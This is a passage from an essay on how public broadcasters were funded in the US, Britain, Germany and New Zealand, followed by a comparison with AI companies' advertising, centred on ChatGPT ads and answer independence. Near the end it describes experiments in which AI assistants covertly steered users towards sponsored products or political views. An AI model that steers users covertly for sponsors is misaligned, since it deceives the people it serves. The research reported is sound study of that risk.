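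In April 1952 the FCC reserved 242 television channels for education. The same order ended a freeze on new stations that had begun in 1948 and opened the UHF band to television, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. The 1934 plan would have taken frequencies from stations that were making money, but most of the later reservations covered frequencies nobody was using yet, which were easier to get because they were worth less. Few people had FM receivers in 1945, and about two-thirds of the reserved television channels were on UHF, which most sets in 1952 could not receive.

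Reserving channels kept them available for schools and community groups that needed years to raise money, but it did not pay for programmes. In the 1967 financial year, 119 educational television stations spent a total of $62 million. Procter & Gamble alone spent more than twice as much on television, according to Goldin's *Financing Public Broadcasting*. State and local governments and state universities provided half of the stations' income, and viewers' subscriptions provided only 8 per cent.

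### The tax that Congress never passed

Goldin had been executive secretary of the Carnegie Commission, a panel of 15 that a charitable foundation set up in 1965 to study educational television. The commission's *Public Television* (1967) proposed a new non-profit corporation to pay for programmes, with money from a tax on television sets. The tax would start at 2 per cent and rise to 5 per cent, raising $40 million in the first year and eventually $100 million a year. This would go into a trust fund, so the corporation would not have to ask Congress for the money every year. Only the grants for stations' buildings and running costs would go through the normal budget.

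President Johnson accepted almost all of the plan, but not the tax. He asked Congress to set up the corporation with ordinary appropriations and promised to propose a long-term funding scheme within a year. In November 1967, Congress passed the Public Broadcasting Act, which created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). *The History of Public Broadcasting* (Witherspoon and Kovitz, 1987), which the CPB paid for, reports that Johnson never proposed the scheme.

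Goldin explains that postponing the tax suited everyone because it allowed immediate progress. But Congress authorized only $9 million for the CPB's first year, and its appropriations committees cut that to $5 million, an eighth of what the tax would have raised. Johnson also changed the commission's plan for the board. The commission wanted the president to choose six of the twelve members and those six to choose the rest, but under the Act the president nominated all fifteen, with no more than eight from one party.

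According to testimony to the Senate Communications Subcommittee, Congress could still repeal the tax if the CPB did something lawmakers strongly disliked. Goldin answered that repealing a tax would be unusual and would attract public attention, whereas Congress could cut a yearly grant without many people noticing.

President Nixon soon used the weakness that worried Goldin. In June 1972, after his aides complained about political programmes on public television, he vetoed a bill to fund the CPB for two years. The corporation's chairman and president left within months. Congress responded in 1975 by agreeing to approve the CPB's money two years in advance, which made it harder to punish a programme quickly.

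### Do viewers of public television know more?

Public broadcasters generally carry more political and foreign news than their commercial rivals, but people may not learn from it. *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran et al., 2009) tested this by comparing the United States, where public television has a small audience, with Britain, Denmark and Finland. About 1,000 people in each country answered questions about recent events. Americans answered about 40 per cent of the questions on serious international news correctly, the British 59 per cent, and Danes and Finns between 62 and 67 per cent. The gap between people with the most and the least education was about 40 percentage points in the United States and less than 15 in each of the other countries.

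Four countries are too few to show that broadcasting caused these differences. Their schools also differ, and Danes have more practical reasons than Americans to know who governs neighbouring countries. But the smaller gap between more and less educated people fits the idea that people who don't look for news still learn some of it when a popular channel shows it in mid-evening.

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems, but people who are interested in politics may choose public television, so its viewers might know more even if it taught them nothing. Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, including Curran, tried to reduce this problem in *Auntie Knows Best?* (2012), using 2010 surveys from Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea.

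They matched people who watched public television news at least five days a week with people who watched less but were similar in age, education, interest in the news and use of newspapers and radio. For example, they would compare two Canadian graduates in their sixties who reported equal interest in the news, only one of whom watched regularly. They then repeated the comparison for commercial news.

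| Country | Public television news and knowledge |
|---|---|
| Norway, Britain | Regular viewers knew more, with the widest gap over commercial news |
| Canada, Japan | Regular viewers knew more, with a smaller gap |
| South Korea | Almost no difference between public and commercial news |
| Italy | Regular viewers of public news knew less than similar people |

The public broadcasters did best where most of their funding was public and the law made them most independent of the government. Italy's RAI was the least independent of the six. In Britain, regular viewers of BBC news did best, followed by viewers of Channel 4, which is publicly owned but sells advertising, and then viewers of ITV. Soroka and colleagues acknowledge that six countries are too few to test these patterns statistically.

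Some of the British results suggest that the matching did not fully account for differences between people who chose to watch and those who didn't. Regular ITV viewers knew less than similar people who watched less ITV news, though watching the news seems unlikely to have reduced their knowledge. BBC viewers also knew more about sport and celebrities, subjects the BBC was not expected to teach better than ITV, so they may have paid more attention to everything.

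Studies that question the same people more than once can deal with this better, because they measure what each person knew at the start. Soroka and colleagues cite a Norwegian study that found no advantage for the public broadcaster's news, and a study in Denmark and the Netherlands that found an advantage only in some circumstances. More recently, a survey of Germans linked public news to political knowledge and participation, and the researchers tried to account for other explanations (Marketing Center Münster's *Can Public Broadcasting News Save Democracy in Digital Times?*). An independent, well-funded public broadcaster probably informs people somewhat better than commercial news does, but by less than the simple comparisons imply.

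### Sesame Street

The best evidence that a public programme taught people something comes from American children's television. *Sesame Street* began in November 1969, mostly on public stations, and aimed to prepare poor children for school. Most popular children's programmes at the time were cartoons or other entertainment, and none focused on academic skills as it did.

The Educational Testing Service first tried to evaluate the programme by encouraging randomly chosen families to watch, but so many of the other families watched too that the comparison failed. In the second year the researchers went to two cities where poor families could hardly receive the programme. They gave some families cable television in Winston-Salem and UHF converters in Los Angeles. The children in these families gained 0.36 standard deviations more on a vocabulary test than the other children, or roughly an extra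 year of learning. But the researchers had also encouraged these families to watch, so some of the gain may have come from parents paying more attention to letters and numbers.

Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, avoided this problem by using accidental differences in television reception. In some counties the nearest station carrying the programme was on VHF, which most people could receive, and in others it was on UHF, which only 54 per cent of households with a television could receive in 1969. Kearney and Levine compared children young enough to watch before starting school with slightly older ones who were not, and tested whether the difference between the two groups was larger where reception was good.

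In an interview, AEA's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney said that good rather than poor reception of the programme reduced children's likelihood of falling behind in school by 16 per cent. If 20 out of 100 children would otherwise have been in a lower grade than their age suggested, about 17 were. The effect was larger for boys. The published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019), could not show whether the effect lasted, because its estimates for education and earnings in adulthood were too imprecise.

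The census data do not identify which children watched, and the study does not rule out that a commercial network could have made the programme. Still, public television reached millions of small children with a programme that advertisers had not paid for. About a third of the population could not receive it, and it would have reached more children if the FCC had reserved better channels. The programme has since needed other sources of money. From 2016 its makers sold new episodes first to HBO, a subscription channel, and public stations had to wait nine months for them. A later deal with Netflix ended the wait.

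### How federal funding ended in the United States

Approving the CPB's money in advance protected it from the president better than from Congress. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the corporation to stop funding NPR and PBS, the national public radio and television services, which he accused of bias. In July Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. The CPB began to shut down in August, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

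The stations had other income, and most survived. Federal money had provided roughly 15 per cent of the public broadcasting system's revenue, but more than half for some rural stations, which have fewer potential donors. South Dakota Public Broadcasting laid off the presenter Lori Walsh and cancelled her public affairs programme. Listeners' donations later paid for her return as a podcaster (Folkenflik (2026), in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*). NPR's public editor expects larger changes to the public radio network (McBride (2026), in *One year ago Congress killed the CPB*).

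Donations have done more for American broadcasting than the failure of the Radio Music Fund in 1924 suggested. Viewers and listeners, who gave little in the 1960s, became one of public broadcasting's largest sources of money. But stations that depend on donors have a reason to serve people who can afford to give. Stations also accept corporate sponsorship, and the sponsors' announcements have become more like commercials since the 1980s. Witherspoon and Kovitz call this the system's "compromise with advertising".

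The CPB had also always been small. Its last full annual grant, $535 million, came to about $1.60 per American. The BBC's licence fee raises about £3.8 billion a year, or roughly £55 per person in Britain.

### The BBC's shrinking income

No British government has abolished the licence fee, but several have reduced its value to the BBC. In 2010, after a few days of private talks, ministers froze the fee for six years and made the BBC take over the cost of the World Service, which the Foreign Office had funded. In 2015 they made it responsible for free licences for people over 75, and in 2022 they froze the fee for another two years. According to the UK government's *Britain’s Story* (2025), a consultation paper on the next charter, the BBC's real income from the fee fell by more than 30 per cent in a decade.

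Households have also been giving up their licences, with the number falling from about 26 million in 2018 to fewer than 24 million in 2025. They need a licence only to watch live television on any channel or to use the BBC's streaming service, so someone who watches only Netflix does not have to pay. In October 2026 a committee of MPs warned that without change the BBC faced "managed decline" (UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026)). A House of Lords committee had told the government that it must either fund any new duties it gave the BBC or accept that the BBC would do less elsewhere (UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026)).

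The current charter ends on 31 December 2027, and ministers have to decide how to fund the BBC after that. One option is to require a licence for streaming services too, which could raise an additional £1.6 billion a year at the current price (Priestley, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*, 2026). Another is a charge on every household, collected through broadband, utility or council tax bills. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, rejected this charge in July 2026 as too difficult for most families to accept, but on 8 December she said the government was considering it and had ruled out only general taxation and full commercialization (Inquisitr, *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy*, 2026). The government plans to publish its preferred option before Christmas.

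A household charge could be lower than the present £180 fee because more households would pay it. If 24 million households now paid the full fee, spreading the same total over all of Britain's roughly 28.6 million would cost each about £150. The charge would also end people's right to opt out by giving up live television.

Other proposals would reduce the government's control. *BBC Charter Review*, by the British Broadcasting Challenge campaign, calls for a permanent BBC that does not need its charter renewed. Deegan's *Public Media 2028* suggests a £20 billion endowment for public-service news, with paid subscriptions for much of the rest. At a 4 per cent return, the endowment would produce £800 million a year that ministers could not easily cut, but someone would first have to provide the £20 billion.

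### Germany's commission and New Zealand's charter

German politicians have less power over how much public broadcasters receive. Since 2013 every household has paid a flat charge, now €18.36 a month, whether or not it owns a television. The public broadcasters, chiefly ARD and ZDF, tell the KEF, an independent commission of 16 experts, how much money they need for the next four years. The KEF checks the figures and recommends a charge, which all 16 state parliaments must approve. For 2021 to 2024 the KEF accepted only about half of the extra €3 billion the broadcasters asked for.

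Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1994 that the states may not use the broadcasting charge to influence programmes, and may depart from the commission's figure only for narrow reasons, such as the burden on households. In December 2020 one state, Saxony-Anhalt, blocked an increase of 86 cents a month. The broadcasters sued, and the following summer the court imposed the increase itself. The states then failed to approve a rise to €18.94 a month for 2025, and ARD and ZDF went to court again.

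Protecting the broadcasters' funding did not keep politics out of appointments. In 2009 conservative politicians on ZDF's administrative board blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. In 2014 the Constitutional Court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. The KEF's checks also did not prevent waste. In 2022 the head of RBB, Berlin's public broadcaster, lost her job in a scandal over expenses and perks.

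New Zealand tried to give a public mission to a broadcaster that already depended on advertising. Since the late 1980s, Television New Zealand (TVNZ) had been a state-owned company required to make a profit. In 2003 a Labour government gave it a charter that required it to inform and educate, reflect Māori perspectives and serve minority audiences. The government still expected dividends. It provided about NZ$15 million a year for charter programmes, while advertising brought in more than NZ$300 million.

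TVNZ's managers therefore had to choose, for each hour of the evening, between following the charter and protecting the source of almost all the company's income. They made some programmes that would not otherwise have existed, but critics and rival broadcasters complained that charter money was paying for popular shows. A National government repealed the charter in 2011. TVNZ 7, an advertising-free channel launched with temporary public funding, closed the next year. In 2023 another Labour government abandoned a plan to merge TVNZ with the country's non-commercial public radio service.

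### Taste, compulsion and competition

Some critics object that public broadcasters give people what officials think is good for them. Reith came close to admitting this in 1924, when he wrote that "few know what they want, and very few what they need". His BBC kept Sundays so solemn that in the 1930s many listeners tuned to Radio Luxembourg, a commercial station on the continent, and British advertisers paid to reach them. The BBC began systematic audience research only in 1936. Its early years show that a monopoly can neglect a large audience, even though Steiner's example suggested that a single owner could serve more tastes than competing channels would. The BBC changed under pressure, first from the war, when it launched a lighter service for the troops, and then from ITV.

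This criticism is weaker now, because 94 per cent of British adults use the BBC in an average month. But the government accepts in its consultation paper that poorer people, disabled people and those from ethnic minorities use it less and feel less positive about how it reflects their lives, though they pay the same licence fee as everyone else.

The fee is also compulsory. Watching live television without a licence is a criminal offence, with a fine of up to £1,000. About three-quarters of the people convicted are women, probably because they are more often at home when an inspector calls. A subscription would let people choose, but it would also exclude viewers whom the BBC could serve at no extra cost. The stronger defence of making everyone pay is that people who never watch the BBC still benefit from living among better-informed voters. That defence depends on how much people learn from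 public broadcasters, so the weaknesses in the studies of knowledge matter.

Commercial companies complain that a free public service takes their customers. The economists Berry and Waldfogel found some evidence for this in American radio in 1999. Public stations playing classical music seemed to displace commercial ones in large cities, where the market could have supported them, but were more useful in smaller places. For news, Annika Sehl, Richard Fletcher and Robert Picard compared European Union countries in 2020 and found little sign that commercial media were weaker where public broadcasters were stronger, though comparisons between countries have the same limits here as they do for knowledge.

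Public funding does not guarantee fearless journalism either. The BBC's governors were supposed to protect programme makers from ministers, but in 1985 they postponed a documentary about Northern Ireland after the home secretary objected to it. In 2004 the chairman and director-general both resigned after a judge criticized a report about the government's case for war in Iraq. A crisis can also start with the broadcaster's own mistake, as in November 2025, when another director-general resigned over a programme that had misleadingly edited a speech by President Trump. Trust in BBC News had already fallen by 15 percentage points since 2018, although other news organizations had seen similar declines. The political scientist Ken Newton argues that politicians and commercial rivals both gain from weakening public broadcasters, so criticism from either calls for some caution.

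### Which designs lasted

| System | Main source of money | Who sets the amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Fee on households that watch live television | Government, usually for several years | Survives with much less money |
| ARD and ZDF | Charge on every household | Independent commission and state parliaments, subject to the courts | Survives, with lawsuits over increases |
| CPB | Federal budget | Congress, two years ahead | Closed after Congress withdrew its money |
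| TVNZ under its charter | Advertising | Mostly the market | Parliament repealed the charter |

Germany's broadcasters have the strongest protection because they can enforce it in court. When a state refused to pay, a court could compare the state's decision with a figure from an independent body. The BBC, by contrast, can only negotiate its funding. A multi-year fee protected it from sudden punishment but not from a series of freezes, each of which looked modest when ministers announced it.

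The licence fee also helped the BBC by keeping it out of the advertising market, which gave ITV a reason to want the fee to continue. In 1985 Margaret Thatcher's government, which was interested in putting advertisements on the BBC, asked a committee under the economist Alan Peacock to study the idea. ITV warned that it would lose revenue, and the committee recommended against advertising. American commercial broadcasters had a similar interest in 1967, when CBS gave the new CPB $1 million. But by 2025 they had little to fear from the CPB's closure, because a few public stations selling commercials would hardly affect their income.

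Public broadcasters can survive on yearly funding. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation has depended on money from Parliament since the 1950s and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation since the 1970s. Both have suffered cuts, but neither has closed. They are national broadcasters with large audiences, and a government that closed one would have to answer to its viewers. The CPB, by contrast, was a funding body that few viewers could have named, and support for it had become a partisan question.

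These are only a few cases, and causation may run the other way, since a country that values public broadcasting is more likely to protect it well. New Zealand's experience is easier to interpret because the company and its audience stayed the same while the mission changed. The charter had little effect on the broadcaster, which still earned almost all of its money from advertisers. Soroka and colleagues similarly found that the public broadcasters that relied most on commercial income, in Italy and South Korea, informed viewers no better than their rivals did.

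## How far do AI companies' incentives resemble those of early broadcasters?

Like the shops and radio makers that opened stations in the early 1920s, OpenAI gave away a service before it found a way to pay for it. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described advertising as "a last resort", according to Emerging Europe's *Ads infinitum*. Less than two years later the company was selling advertisements in ChatGPT. As with a 1920s station, advertisers will pay to reach people who use the service for little or nothing. But OpenAI depends on advertisers much less, because it can also charge its users and sell to businesses.

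### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on its free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Under the original rules, set out in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements carry a label and appear below the answer. They may not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI predicts are under 18. Users of the free plan can refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

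OpenAI's advertising sales grew quickly. In the spring they were running at just over $100 million a year, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. On 31 August OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the figure at $1 billion. Both figures scale up a short recent period to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ChatGPT Ads covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company wants $2.5 billion in ad sales in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

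EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI selects ads when, for example, a ChatGPT user asks for a week of cheap dinners. Software converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and searches for matching ads. A language model trained for the purpose proposes candidates based on the chat. Other checks assess each ad's relevance and how likely the user is to engage with it, and remove ads that break OpenAI's policies or duplicate another.

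An auction then decides between the remaining candidates. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Usually, such a system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. For example, a meal-kit company might bid $5 with a score of 0.4, for a result of 2.0, while a grocery service bids $3 with a score of 0.8, for 2.4. The grocery service wins despite its lower bid and pays $2.50 per click, the amount it needed to match its rival's result (2.0 divided by 0.8).

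### What answer independence covers

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a commitment it calls answer independence. EconoTimes reports that the models and code that choose advertisements are separate from those that write the answers. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not users' conversations. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) adds that OpenAI's system decides where every advertisement appears, even when an outside agency manages the campaign. If these arrangements work as described, an advertiser in ChatGPT has far less power than Revlon had over *The $64,000 Question*.

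The promise still leaves some room for influence. Separate software prevents an advertiser from buying a mention in an answer, but OpenAI decides what to train the answering model to do. If it rewarded the model for conversations that bring people back or lead to purchases, the answers could come to suit advertisers even if the two systems never interacted. In January OpenAI said that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but users cannot check this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) points out that without access to the training data and methods, nobody outside the company can audit whether it has biased answers towards a product.

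Excluding sensitive topics also involves judgement. WeightWatchers, which sells weight-loss programmes, is among the advertisers whose results OpenAI has publicized, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). WeightWatchers' advertisements may well appear only beside recipes and shopping questions, but at this scale software has to determine when a conversation about dinner becomes one about health.

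### Limits that have already moved

OpenAI has since loosened several of its February rules. It first said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first, but the auction also considers how much each will pay. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports that by May, American advertisers could reach people who had not logged in. In February the company promised guardrails against narrow targeting, but in August it listed "custom audiences" among its tools. In online advertising, that term usually means a list of specific people the advertiser wants to reach.

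The formats have changed too. OpenAI said in an August announcement that it would look for "more native ways" for businesses to reach people, meaning advertisements that resemble the material around them. In September, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advertisement chat with an agent paid for by the business. In October, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced picture advertisements that users see while they wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. When OpenAI was developing conversational advertisements in the spring, The Next Web (2026) warned that the format could blur the line between paid and unpaid content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried.

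None of these changes breaks OpenAI's promise of answer independence, and the company said from the start that it would add ad formats. But AT&T's station WEAF also began with strict rules of its own, and the industry gave them up in small steps once more of its income depended on doing so. OpenAI's promise is likewise voluntary. Keeping it costs little at present because advertising made up only about one-fortieth of the company's revenue in August, when total revenue was heading for more than $40 billion a year, according to SiliconANGLE. Its target for advertising revenue in 2030 is more than twice that total.

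### What the other companies do

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* said that Claude would stay free of advertisements because the company wanted it to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Anthropic promoted the decision with Super Bowl commercials in which an assistant interrupts its own advice to recommend a product. Refusing advertisements costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has fewer free users.

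Other companies fall in between:

- **Google** said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, Fortune (2026) reported. It was already showing them in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine.
- **Microsoft** has put advertisements in its Copilot assistant since soon after Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with them in 2024.
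- **Meta** announced that from December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram, including advertisements. A company can therefore profit from what users tell an assistant without putting any advertising in the chat.
- **xAI**, now part of SpaceX, has been the most open about mixing the two. In August 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in the suggestions of its assistant, Grok.

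A company that rejects advertising may later adopt it. Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", but they later funded Google through advertising. Simon recalls in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that Netflix's Reed Hastings called advertising "exploitation" in 2020, and that five years later Netflix earned more than $1.5 billion from it. Perplexity, by contrast, has largely withdrawn from advertising.

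### Mission and ownership

Like many early broadcasters, OpenAI has a stated public mission, but it comes from the organisation's founding documents, not from a licence. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors but remained under the non-profit's control. Investors' returns were capped, with the first investors limited to 100 times their original stake. The manufacturers who formed the British Broadcasting Company in 1922 had accepted a much lower limit of 7.5 per cent a year.

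A public corporation replaced the British shareholders after four years, whereas OpenAI moved towards ordinary ownership. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Investors exchanged their stakes, which had capped returns, for normal shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

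The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged this change, but they let it go ahead after obtaining conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the foundation can stop a model's release. The company must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

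These conditions are far more specific than the American public interest standard, but they mainly concern safety and control of the board. If the directors treat advertising as an ordinary business decision, they may weigh profit against the mission. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how directors strike that balance. ChatGPT's users are therefore in much the same position as WLBT's viewers before 1966, who could complain to the FCC but had no right to a hearing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation but reached the opposite decision on advertising, so this legal form evidently does little to determine whether a company runs ads.

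### The pressure of costs

EMARKETER reports that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and that internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. A projected loss that large gives the company an obvious reason to sell whatever it can.

Anthropic's finances show that a company can refuse advertising and still grow large. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, it reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and blamed mainly expensive short-term computing contracts. Fortune's account of the filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), also reports about $895 billion in future spending commitments, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

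These commitments put AI companies in a similar position to the radio station owners of 1925, who kept having to buy better transmitters, but on a vastly larger scale. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, which is still extremely fast. If its business sales stopped growing, the company would have a strong reason to reconsider its refusal of advertising.

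### Would users notice?

Experiments suggest that most people would not notice paid recommendations inside an answer. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalized product advertisements into its replies. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot was doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

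In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 participants pick a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search page, 22 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, hardly more than chance would produce. When the assistant tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61 per cent did. Most did not realize that it was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label made no clear difference.

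Both experiments tested a kind of advertising that OpenAI has promised not to sell, rather than the separate box it sells below the answer. They give an idea of how much revenue the promise could cost. An advertiser who pays per sale would get nearly three times as many sales from a persuasive assistant as from a prominent place in search results. But the participants were choosing a free book and probably had no strong preference, so the difference might be much smaller for a car or a mortgage.

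Research on political persuasion has produced mixed results. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to hidden advertising. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

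These results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on what the person is doing. An assistant that tries to persuade can be very effective, but occasional slanted remarks do little to change an opinion someone already holds. Shoppers who ask which of two unfamiliar products to buy want a recommendation and may have no opinion to overcome. If so, hidden influence over purchases is a more immediate concern than gradual political indoctrination, though nobody has tested either over several years.

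### Where the comparison with radio breaks down

| | American radio in the 1920s | AI assistants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charging users | Stations could not tell who was listening | Companies can require an account and a payment |
| Serving one more person | Costs nothing | Uses computing for every answer |
| Number of providers | Interference limits it | No physical limit, but leading models are very expensive to build |
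| What people receive | Everyone in range hears the same programme | Each user gets a private answer |
| Main source of income | Advertising, by about 1930 | Subscriptions and business sales, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What the service does | Supplies programmes | Also carries out tasks for the user |

Radio came to depend on advertising partly because stations had no way to charge listeners, whereas AI companies can and do charge users. A company with paying customers could lose revenue if they stop trusting it, so it has a reason to keep advertisers at a distance, which no early station had. But subscriptions alone may not be enough to support an assistant with a mass audience. Most people do not pay for a chatbot, and Simon expects many never will.

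The main economic argument for free broadcasting was that an extra listener cost the station nothing. That argument is weaker for AI companies because each answer costs them money. Advertising revenue of a billion dollars a year, spread over a billion weekly users, is about a dollar per user, although many of those users live in places where OpenAI had barely begun to sell advertising. If advertising alone had to pay for the free service, the company would have a reason to give free users shorter answers or a cheaper model.

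AI assistants answer each user privately, which makes outside inspection much harder than it was for broadcasting. Government inspectors could show that the station KIEV had broken its promises by recording it for three days, because they heard what every listener heard. An inspector who questions ChatGPT learns only how it answers those questions that day. In *Advertising in AI systems*, Wu and Bao (2025) distinguish advertisements kept separate from the answer, like OpenAI's, from those included in it, as when a new shoe company pays for the assistant to discuss its product among established brands. They point out that advertisements within answers would be difficult to reproduce or even verify, since the output varies with the wording of the question and partly at random.

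Wu and Bao identify another risk that has no parallel in radio. Companies train their models partly on users' reactions to earlier answers. If some of those answers contained paid material that was not marked in the training data, the model could keep favouring a product after the sponsor stopped paying. A radio station that lost a sponsor could drop the slogan. Keeping advertisements outside the answers, as OpenAI does, largely avoids this problem.

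Assistants can also act for their users, and here a promise about advertising may be too narrow. OpenAI introduced a feature in September 2025 that let people buy from some online sellers inside a chat, then dropped it the following March. Anthropic has said it is interested in having Claude handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. If an assistant buys a pair of running shoes for a user, the user may never see the alternatives. A seller would then have reason to pay the AI company a commission for being chosen, which could distort the choice as much as an advertisement would. Anthropic has ruled out letting advertisers influence Claude's responses, but any company that earned commissions would face this conflict of interest whether or not it called them advertising.

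### What survives when channels are unlimited

Steiner's example, in which the first three channels all show light entertainment, depends on a shortage of channels, which does not constrain an AI assistant. An assistant can explain a Latin poem to one person while helping thousands of others choose a sofa, so people with minority tastes don't have to wait for a ninth channel. In this respect, an assistant funded by advertising is much better than a radio station funded by advertising.

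As in early broadcasting, what a service is worth to its users can differ from what advertisers will pay for it. Someone who asks about running shoes may earn OpenAI $3 with a single click. A student who spends an evening on calculus may value the help far more, but gives advertisers little opportunity to sell anything. OpenAI still has reasons to serve the student, who may later subscribe or ask a shopping question. But advertising revenue gives it more reason to improve product comparisons than mathematics lessons, and conversations about subjects excluded from advertising, such as mental health, earn no advertising revenue. These conversations somewhat resemble the unsponsored programmes of the 1940s, which some stations moved to hours when few people were listening.

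Anderson and Coate's argument about exclusive access also applies to AI assistants. In their model, audiences restrain a station's advertising only if a close substitute is available. Users can choose among many assistants and switch in minutes, but an assistant that remembers months of conversations is harder to replace than a radio station, because a new one knows nothing about them. Memory is useful to users, but it also gives the company more freedom to do things they dislike without losing them.

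Search engines and social media are a closer comparison in these respects than radio. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) treats generative AI, search engines and social media as one kind of business, in which companies often put engagement and revenue ahead of public welfare. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders complain that paid and unpaid results on Google are sometimes impossible to tell apart. But billions of people still use Google, and most would presumably rather see advertisements than pay for it.

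### Warnings and the case for free access

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day it began testing advertisements and explained her reasons in the New York Times. She worried that the revenue would give OpenAI a growing incentive to override its rules on advertisements, as she thought had happened at Facebook. She expected the first advertisements to follow the rules, and she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She also argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden motive.

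Schneier and Sanders expect AI companies to profit by manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors, and they think conversation makes the manipulation easier to do and harder to notice.

OpenAI replies that advertising pays for access. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and most of them would probably not pay for it. In a 2023 Bloomberg Intelligence survey cited by Emerging Europe, 93 per cent of people said they would not pay more than $10 a month for a chatbot. For someone who cannot afford a tutor or a lawyer, a good free assistant with advertisements is much better than none. Users who dislike the advertisements can refuse them and accept fewer messages, an option no commercial radio station offered.

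This is a strong argument for having some advertising, but it does not fully describe OpenAI's plans. The free service ran for three years without advertisements, and in 2026 other income still pays for most of it. Many of the people who see advertisements will be paying customers. In forecasts obtained by The Information and cited by Emerging Europe, OpenAI expects subscribers to its $20 plan, which has no advertisements, to fall from 44 million to 9 million in 2026, and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan with advertisements, to rise from 3 million to 112 million. At American prices, OpenAI would lose $700 million a month in subscriptions to the $20 plan and gain $872 million in subscriptions to Go, before counting any advertising revenue from the new Go subscribers. The real gain would be smaller because Go is cheaper in some countries.

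So far, events fit Hitzig's warning better than Schneier and Sanders's. OpenAI has loosened several limits within months, as she feared, but there is no good evidence that it has let advertisers influence its answers. The company says its measures of users' trust have stayed strong throughout. Those measures may show that people tolerate a labelled ad below the answer, but they would be much less useful for detecting bias in the answers themselves, because most people in the experiments trusted recommendations that someone had paid for.

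## Which broadcasting rules could work for commercial AI?

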